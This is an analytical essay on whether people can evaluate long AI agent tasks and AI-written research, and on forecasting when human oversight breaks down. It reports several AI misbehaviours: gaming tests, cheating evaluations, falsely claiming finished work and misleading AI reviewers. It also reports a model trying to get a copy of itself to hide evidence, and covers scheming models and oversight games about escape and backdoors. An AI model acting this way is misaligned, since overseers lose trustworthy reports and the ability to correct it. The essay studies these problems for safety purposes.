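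The Bun translation was ordinary software engineering with a large set of automatic tests, the kind of work on which Greenblatt would expect fewer problems, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. But Sumner's method suggests a partial remedy. His AI reviewers received only the code and none of the author's explanations, so a persuasive write-up couldn't influence their reviews. This is harder to arrange for a research project, where the write-up is a large part of the result.

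An experiment could test the two claims separately. Researchers would use records of long tasks in which they already knew every skipped step and cheat. One group of reviewers would get the complete records and plenty of time, while another would get the agent's summaries and an AI reviewer. If the first group found nearly everything and the second missed a lot, both Hubinger and Greenblatt would be right. If the first group also missed a lot, people would already be closer to the threshold than Hubinger thought.

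### How much people read in practice

Reviewers' ability to understand a change only helps if they look at it. In a study by He and colleagues of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company, human review became sparser as the number of changes grew. Reviewers did not seem to be giving AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. Changes the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the company set its productivity target, the AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance.

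Reviewers apparently gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as others, and attention fell because there were so many more changes to review. By April 2026, about 90% of changes carried the AI label. The company coped partly by letting automatic reviewers approve some changes with no person involved.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI research software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, and this rate barely changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors suitably, which suggests that a small number of prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors whom the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early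 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects closed most changes made by a person and an AI system together without explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would normally expect the opposite, since core members know the code better. Open-source projects may also discuss changes informally in ways these counts miss, so a change with no formal review may still have been read.

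All three studies count individual code changes, which are mostly short. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. A long agentic task may reach its reviewers as dozens of such changes, each easy enough to read. Reviewers who approve them one at a time don't learn whether the combined work is sound, just as a reviewer approving Bun's temporary block size couldn't have learned from that change that nobody would replace it.

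He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human approval, set targets for how thoroughly people review the others, and track the code that people no longer examine. A developer that did this would already have written part of an advance statement of where its human evaluation stops.

### When evaluators can't agree on what counts as success

METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Much of the scoring is automatic, so one might hope that the measurement would still work once people can no longer check long tasks themselves.

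In June 2026, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

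| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three are for the same model on the same tasks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

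The shortage of long tasks makes this worse. Long tasks are expensive to build, and a person has to spend days on each to establish how long it takes, so a few spoiled attempts can remove most of the evidence about a model's upper limit. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate of over 270 hours lies well beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks.

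The measurement therefore depends on human judgement, although it looks automatic. Someone has to decide which strategies break the rules of a task, and then find them in the record. Even the cautious figure of 11.3 hours depends on METR having found the cheating, since any it missed counted as success. METR still concluded that the model was not far more capable than its best competitors, but it based this on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

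METR was somewhat reassured by how easy the misbehaviour was to see, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch open cheating, it would probably catch more serious tendencies too. It also warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might only have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

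Companies' claims about long tasks need similar care. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition leaves open how often the people directing the system have to correct it, and whether they notice every time they should. A low number of corrections could mean either that the system needed little help or that people missed its mistakes. OpenAI could distinguish the two by planting faults in some of the tasks and counting how often people intervened.

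### Reading the records afterwards

A developer can also wait until something goes wrong and then examine the records. METR and Redwood Research examined such records in August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board during the week in question. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

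Three people did the investigation, working at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the part of their report that beSpacific (2026) republished. Even if all three had spent eight hours a day reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They must have selected what to read, whether by searching, sampling or using AI models to sort the material.

Reviewing a selection of records works reasonably well in an investigation, because the investigators know that something happened, roughly when, and which agents to start with. They could describe behaviour that many agents shared. Showing by the same method that none of the other agents did anything else of concern is much harder. Someone reviewing the records of an ordinary week always faces that harder task, and has no known incident to start from.

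## Can people evaluate research produced by AI?

Someone can at least run a program that an AI agent writes, but a reviewer of its research has to judge whether the evidence supports its claim. This matters especially for AI safety, because a leading proposal for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI agents do much of the alignment research (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If people misjudge that research, they could rely on it to approve a dangerous system.

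Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could happen even if the agents never try to sabotage the work.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They call a task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as with judging what a paper's results imply.

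Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though the rule for doing so is hard to write down. A fuzzy task counts as hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, one generation of AI agents helps people research the safety of the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. At first, people choose the research directions and combine the evidence. Later, agents invent the measures and draft the assessments, and people act more like a funding body reading its grant holders' reports.

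Bowkis and colleagues worry most about two judgements in this plan. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model in a situation where it could do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its score on honesty tests or signals from inside the model. The first judgement is how much evidence these results give about how the model would behave in such a situation. The second is how to combine many such results into a single estimate.

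### Why AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers face the same two judgements and make mistakes in them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for, and a reviewer might not think to look at file names.
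- Agents that share training data and internal settings are likely to share errors too.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and an assessment may rest on more papers than anyone can relate to one another.
- A solution for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Earlier experiments support the concern about optimisation pressure, and code review at software companies shows how volume affects reviewers' attention. Strange mistakes may be a less lasting problem, because once one person notices a revealing file name, everyone can check for it. The argument about incomprehensible research is a prediction about future systems.

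Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors in current models' work. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Greenblatt has also observed models overstating their results. But the developers knew that the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every false claim. The figures show that models produce misleading work, but they don't show whether reviewers would notice it.

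### Ten sound papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if reviewers judge every paper correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is very strong. But all ten might rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them fails.

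Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before the research, that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the model passed, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. The theory the papers share has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, each test has a 50% chance of catching a scheming model. If it is wrong, none of the tests can catch one. Each paper can correctly report that a scheming model would pass its test 55% of the time (10% + 90% × 50%).

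The chance that a scheming model passes all n tests depends on whether we account for the shared theory:

If the papers were independent: 0.55^n

With the shared theory: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n

Bayes' rule turns these into the remaining risk that the model is scheming:

| Papers, all favourable | Risk if a reader treats them as independent | Risk with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
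| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten papers, the true risk is about 39 times what the reader believes. Another 90 papers of the same kind would barely reduce it, but one study of the theory itself could reduce the risk much more. If that study raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99%, the risk after the original ten papers would fall to about 0.3%.

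This example is easy because everyone knows what the papers share. In practice, perhaps nobody has noticed the common assumption, and the human reviewers may hold it too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that dependencies can exist across a group of papers even when no two of them are correlated. A developer could base its assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent picks them, the developer has to trust the agent's choice.

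A developer trying to find the point where human evaluation fails needs to measure more than a reviewer's accuracy on single papers. In the example, she could judge all ten papers correctly and still approve a model that has a one-in-40 chance of scheming because she thinks the chance is one in 1,600.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

Evaluating mathematical research can be slow, even though it should be among the easiest kinds of research to evaluate because a proof is either valid or not. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and reports that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

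On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean.

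Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier steps. If the program accepts the proof, people can be almost certain, without reading the proof, that the formal statement is true. This saves a lot of work when the proof is hundreds of pages long.

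People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so by convention 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that two different numbers can have a difference of zero. The proof would be valid, but a reader who took the statement as ordinary arithmetic would believe something false. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Even if the statement is only a few lines long, a reader has to understand every definition it uses.

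The formal proof may also differ from the proof in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code represents a solution, so the result probably stands. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's argument, which mathematicians have been trying to follow.

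Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, and that just one had a Lean verification.

The results without Lean proofs are much less certain to be correct. OpenAI acknowledged that some might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, still gives the formalised share as 42%. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of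 the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Accounts published up to late November describe checks by individual mathematicians but no independent verdict on the whole collection. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the independent panel OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI included any wrong proofs the model had offered for those problems, mathematicians could estimate how often the model produces a convincing proof of something false.

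Experts who examined a particular proof closely found the sign error quickly, so human judgement seems to have held up there. They clearly lack the time to read the rest. There is also some evidence that experts have trouble understanding the texts. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of their favourite problems, though the cause could be bad writing rather than difficult mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

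AI models may help with the backlog by translating proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November that this ability is changing the field. Machines would be able to check far more proofs, but people would have more formal statements to read, some written by the same kind of model that wrote the proofs.

### Research judged by people who had already done it

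Most research can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and the agents couldn't look up the answers. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to ordinary peer review, which is inconsistent and lets a developer submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

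One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing credits. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help.

The original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They objected to poorly chosen data, weak reasoning and dense writing. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

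Human judgement was probably reliable in this study. The graders gave specific reasons, and AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. But the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. The study also had no ground truth beyond their opinion. Most importantly, the papers were bad enough to be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues describe the danger of a paper that looks excellent but is wrong, and this study didn't include one.

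The agents also sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that they ran themselves, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewer might reject everything, since no good paper was available to test it on. The same caution applies to the human graders. A fairer test of both would mix the agents' work with good papers by people and have other experts judge them without knowing who wrote which.

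The method also requires days of expert time to grade each paper. It works only where people have already answered the question, so a developer couldn't use it on research that goes beyond what people have done.

### Research judged by benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, largely avoided the need for human judgement of results. They asked agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, to find training methods that reduce one of ten known faults in small language models, such as sycophancy or deception. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received an automatic score based on several benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

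share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. So an agent can't get a good score by improving the model on only some of the benchmarks.

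For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations run by an automated auditing tool, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults where a comparison was possible. This comparison favours the agents, since they could try again after seeing their scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

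Automatic scorers, some of them AI models, judged this research, though people chose the benchmarks and decided what they measured. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people can evaluate AI research, but it shows that researchers can sometimes arrange the work so that they have much less to evaluate. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed, which would not be true of a fault nobody had thought of. They accept that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

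They also made the agents' work easier to check than a lot of human research. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code. This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, because developers can require agents to document every attempt, which few human researchers would tolerate.

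The monitoring still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved methods in advance. None of the methods that the study reported came from these attempts. But the final judge of suspected cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count may leave out any kind of cheating that this model doesn't recognise.

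### Carlsmith's case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) explains why success of this kind could lead further. It distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. People usually do both. When a researcher reads a colleague's paper, she has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. She has less evidence of this for an AI system, so she must rely more on the paper itself. She can make up some of the difference by studying how the system behaves on tasks she can check, or by using tools that examine its internal workings.

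Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, people check whether a measurement improved, as Chen and colleagues did. In normal science, they interpret experiments and can test an interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. He thinks humans have a fairly strong track record in normal science and a weak one in conceptual research, where disagreements persist.

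Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because a lot of alignment research is normal science. People have evaluated physics and biology reasonably well, and companies that want AI to do research in these fields have a financial reason to work out how to evaluate it. The AI researchers also don't have to be superhuman at first. If they are as good as the best human researchers, they can do a great deal of work quickly, including experiments on better ways for people to evaluate conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build such AI researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

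Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety case for such a system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. But he thinks people may be able to do this part without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human judgement is good enough for it, whether people write the assessment themselves or review one written by an agent. They also think ordinary experiments involve more judgement than Carlsmith's categories might suggest, because an agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

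The results from Chen and colleagues support the first step of Carlsmith's plan, though only for faults that researchers can already measure. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is closer to normal science. People judged the work confidently, but the agents weren't good enough to make judging it difficult. Nobody in either study had to combine evidence into a safety assessment, which is the main point of disagreement. Carlsmith's order of work is sensible, but good results on measurable faults don't show that people can judge the final assessment.

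### Does science correct its own mistakes?

Researchers often approve wrong ideas that later results expose, so science may not need each researcher's judgement to be reliable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works well in physics but point out that it works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

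Correction also requires that people survive the mistake until someone finds it. Belief in the aether did little harm in the 18 years between the experiments and Einstein's theory. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts took a day to find, and the damage was limited to three papers. But if a safety assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, the first clear sign of the error could be the harm the assessment was supposed to prevent. By then, the model may also have helped to assess its successor. If each of ten generations independently carried the 2.5% risk from the earlier example, there would be a 22% chance that at least one approved model was scheming.

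The reply is still strong for most alignment research. Researchers can test a method on a weak model, where failure is harmless, and agents can repeat a 30-minute experiment hundreds of times. Even a flawed model that reaches the public doesn't always cause a disaster. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its sycophantic update within days. The argument against relying on correction applies mainly to faults that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do great damage, and nobody knows how common these will be. Feedback may also slow down, since Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time.

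For each claim in a safety assessment, a developer could therefore ask how anyone would find out that it was wrong, and what would have happened by then. The developer can tolerate some bad judgement by reviewers if a failed experiment on a small model would expose the error, but the reviewers have to be right the first time if only a harmful deployment would expose it.

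## Can the failure be forecast before it happens?

If reviewers have to be right the first time, a developer needs to know beforehand when they are likely to stop being right. Forecasting this means estimating the level of capability at which evaluation fails on a given kind of task, and then the date when models will reach that level. Researchers have much better data on how fast models improve than on how people's judgement of the outputs changes as models improve.

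### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The most direct attempt to relate oversight to capability uses AI models as the overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or contain another, the Houdini. They tried models in both roles, and from the results calculated two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard (E_G) and one as Houdini (E_H). The ratings give the chance that a particular Guard beats a particular Houdini:

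P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

RLHF uses this same curve, in different units, to turn reward scores into preferences. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins one game in 11, or about 9%. If it is 200 points higher, the Guard wins 24% of games.

These ratings measure skill at one game. As a measure of general capability, g, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then assumed that skill at a game depends on general capability in three stages:

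- E = E_low, if g is below g1
- E = E_low + α(g − g1), if g is between g1 and g2
- E = E_high, if g is above g2

A player below g1 is too weak for a little extra capability to help, like a toddler at chess. A player above g2 has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between g1 and g2, skill rises in a straight line with general capability. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 points of general capability add 50 points of skill. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four, and whoever says "21" wins.

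Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly against them. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text chooses between two debaters arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the Guard decides whether a program contains a hidden fault. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

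| Game | Guard's skill as capability rises | Houdini's skill as capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the Houdini's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises faster than the Guard's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Wargames has the lowest, even though its Guards improve with capability and its Houdinis mostly don't. A forecast therefore needs the starting levels as well as the trends.

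Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in the last column from the fitted lines rather than measuring them in games. They allowed the Guard to work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages helps only if Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of equal capability. Suppose both lines have a slope of 1. If Guards and Houdinis of equal capability are evenly matched, splitting a 400-point gap into two stages lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. If Guards have a 400-point advantage, the same split raises the chance from 50% to 58%.

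The study's 14 models also spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The researchers observed no gap as wide as 400 points, and their estimates assume that the lines continue without reaching a plateau.

### From AI overseers to people

The encouraging results in these games come from Guards that improve along with the models they oversee, but people don't improve at that rate. In the model, a human reviewer without AI help has a roughly fixed rating, and only the Houdini's rating can change. If a reviewer starts 200 points ahead and each new generation of models gains 100 points, her chance of success falls from 76% to 64%, 50%, 36% and then 24%. It wouldn't fall at all in a game like Debate, where the Houdini's rating stayed flat as models became more capable. A developer would want to know which of these cases is closer to reviewing real AI work, but experiments with AI Guards can't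 settle that.

There are other reasons to treat the games as weak evidence about people. Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, so a Guard's failure doesn't imply that a human reviewer would fail. They also instructed the Houdinis to work against the Guards, and developers don't normally instruct models to work against the people reviewing their output. The experiments ran from February to April 2025 and used models that are now well behind the best.

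A forecast of when human judgement will fail should also use a measure of general capability that doesn't depend on that judgement. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people's votes, so they would stop rising if voters could no longer recognise better answers.

The plateaus are the most useful idea to apply to human evaluation. If reviewers find 95% of the flaws in the work of four successive models, their detection rate may be on a plateau, in which case those results wouldn't show where the decline begins.

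### How to make a forecast for people

A developer would measure what share of known flaws reviewers find in the work of several successive models, at several levels of difficulty, while keeping the kind of task and the review conditions fixed. It would use these results to predict the share for the next model, record the prediction, and compare it with the measured share once that model exists.

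Suppose reviewers find 95%, 92% and 88% of the planted flaws in the work of three successive models, each the same step up in capability from the last. A straight line fitted to these percentages could eventually go above 100 or below zero, so it is safer to fit the line to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds here are 2.94, 2.44 and 1.99, and the fitted line gives 1.51 for the fourth model, which is 82%. If reviewers then find 79%, the forecast was off by three points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by nine. One success proves little, but several in a row would be a good reason to trust the method for the next model.

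The samples have to be large. With 200 planted flaws per model, chance can move each of these percentages by three to five points either way, so a fall from 88% to 82% could be luck. Testing several levels of difficulty helps, because reviewers will probably start to fail on the hardest tasks first. If their results on day-long tasks began to fall two generations ago, the developer has some idea of what a decline on hour-long tasks might look like.

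A forecast of overall accuracy can also miss a failure, because accuracy can rise overall while falling on the questions that an AI gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reference answers, covering subjects such as deception and unsafe actions by agents. Each answer was the most common choice of three raters. These groups were right on 62.5% of questions without help, and on 64.5% with an AI assistant that split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. But on the questions that Google's Gemini model had got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the assistant.

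Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the difference. Still, a developer that tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded a small improvement while people became much less likely to correct the model's mistakes. For oversight, the measure to forecast is how often people correct those mistakes.

Better models can also make reviewers look worse, or the work look safer, for reasons unrelated to how hard the output is to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that errors become rarer as a model improves, and that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. A developer comparing model generations should therefore plant flaws at the same rate for each one, and run a separate test at the rate reviewers see in their real work.

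Forecasts also need to cover the volume of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a simple case in which this gap grows even though reviewers improve. If an agency halves its error rate but AI triples the number of applications, the agency approves 50% more harmful ones.

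### What comes closest so far

No published study seems to have forecast how well people would judge a later model's outputs and then scored the forecast. AI companies may have done so privately, since they have the raters, the models and the old outputs.

The nearest precedent is a test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI tested whether people could tell short news articles written by a model from those written by journalists, using eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with about 80 participants for each. Accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest version to 52% for the largest, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though participants spent longer on the larger models' articles. The fall was uneven, with 61% accuracy for the second-smallest version and 68% for the third-smallest.

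OpenAI fitted a power law to all eight results, in which each tenfold increase in size lowers accuracy by the same proportion. It didn't use the curve to predict anything, but one can test it after the fact. A power law fitted only to the seven smaller versions predicts 49% for the largest, three points below the actual 52%. Repeating the second-largest version's 55% would have been just as close. The prediction is also slightly below chance, because a power law keeps falling toward zero. A curve that levels off at 50% would suit the problem better.

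The participants judged who wrote an article, not whether it was true or good, so these figures don't show where human evaluation fails in the sense that matters for safety. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a later study of the same question, found that readers' average scores for news text by six models all lay between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, with no statistically significant differences between models. Once accuracy has fallen to chance, there is no further decline to measure, so a test that begins there is too late to forecast the failure.

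A steady average can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed a Reddit community that tries to identify AI-generated media. Overall accuracy didn't fall significantly over the study period. But the odds that members called genuine material fake rose by about 16% a month, while they seemed to get better at spotting AI material at a similar rate. Members had mostly become more suspicious of everything, and a developer's reviewers could do the same, so the developer should forecast missed flaws and false alarms separately.

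Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people to judge models' answers to five kinds of question and plotted the judges' mistakes against how hard people expected each question to be. The judges rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. For the other three kinds of question, the researchers found no level of difficulty at which this was true. People knew which questions were hard but didn't reject answers to them more often.

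The participants were mostly not experts and the models now look primitive, so the error rates are out of date. The result is still a reason not to forecast failure from difficulty alone, because an easy question whose answer is awkward to check can be riskier than a hard anagram.

UK AISI's research agenda includes systematic human error, and its *Cognitive Science* covers how to design evaluation so that people's biases, limited attention and flawed reasoning do less damage to training. A series of forecasts would fit that programme well. Researchers could reasonably start by having people judge each new model's answers to the questions that Shi and colleagues assembled, adding harder questions as the models improve.

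### How early a developer would have to act

A correct forecast is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Suppose a developer expects human evaluation of some kind of task to fail when models reach a time horizon of 16 hours. It needs nine months to test its reviewers properly and prepare a replacement for their judgement. Models keep improving during those months, so the developer has to start at a lower level:

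starting level = failure level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Anthropic gave roughly that figure in *When AI builds itself*, and UK AISI estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At four months per doubling, the time horizon doubles 2.25 times in nine months, growing by a factor of about 4.8. The developer therefore has to start when models reach a time horizon of about 3.4 hours (16 / 4.8).

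METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a shorter doubling time, 89 days, for the period since 2024. At that rate, the time horizon grows about 8.4-fold in nine months, so the developer has to start when it is 1.9 hours. METR later corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days may be a little too short.

| Lead time | Starting level, if time horizons double every 4 months | Starting level, if they double every 89 days |
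|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.7 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 9 months | 3.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 12 months | 2.0 hours | 56 minutes |

The 16 hours is invented for illustration, because nobody has measured such a failure point. The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential, that the developer's nine-month estimate is right (large projects tend to run late), and that its reviewers don't get better or worse in the meantime. The most questionable assumption is that the time horizon determines whether people can judge the work. Bun's creator could accept a million lines of translated code because he had an excellent set of tests, and reviewers can fail on a ten-minute task if they lack the right knowledge.

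Two refinements lower the starting level further. If a new model appears every three months, one might fall just below 3.4 hours and the next well above it, so the developer should act at about 2 hours to be sure of starting in time. If the failure could plausibly come anywhere between 8 and 32 hours, a cautious developer would plan for 8, which halves the starting level to about one hour.

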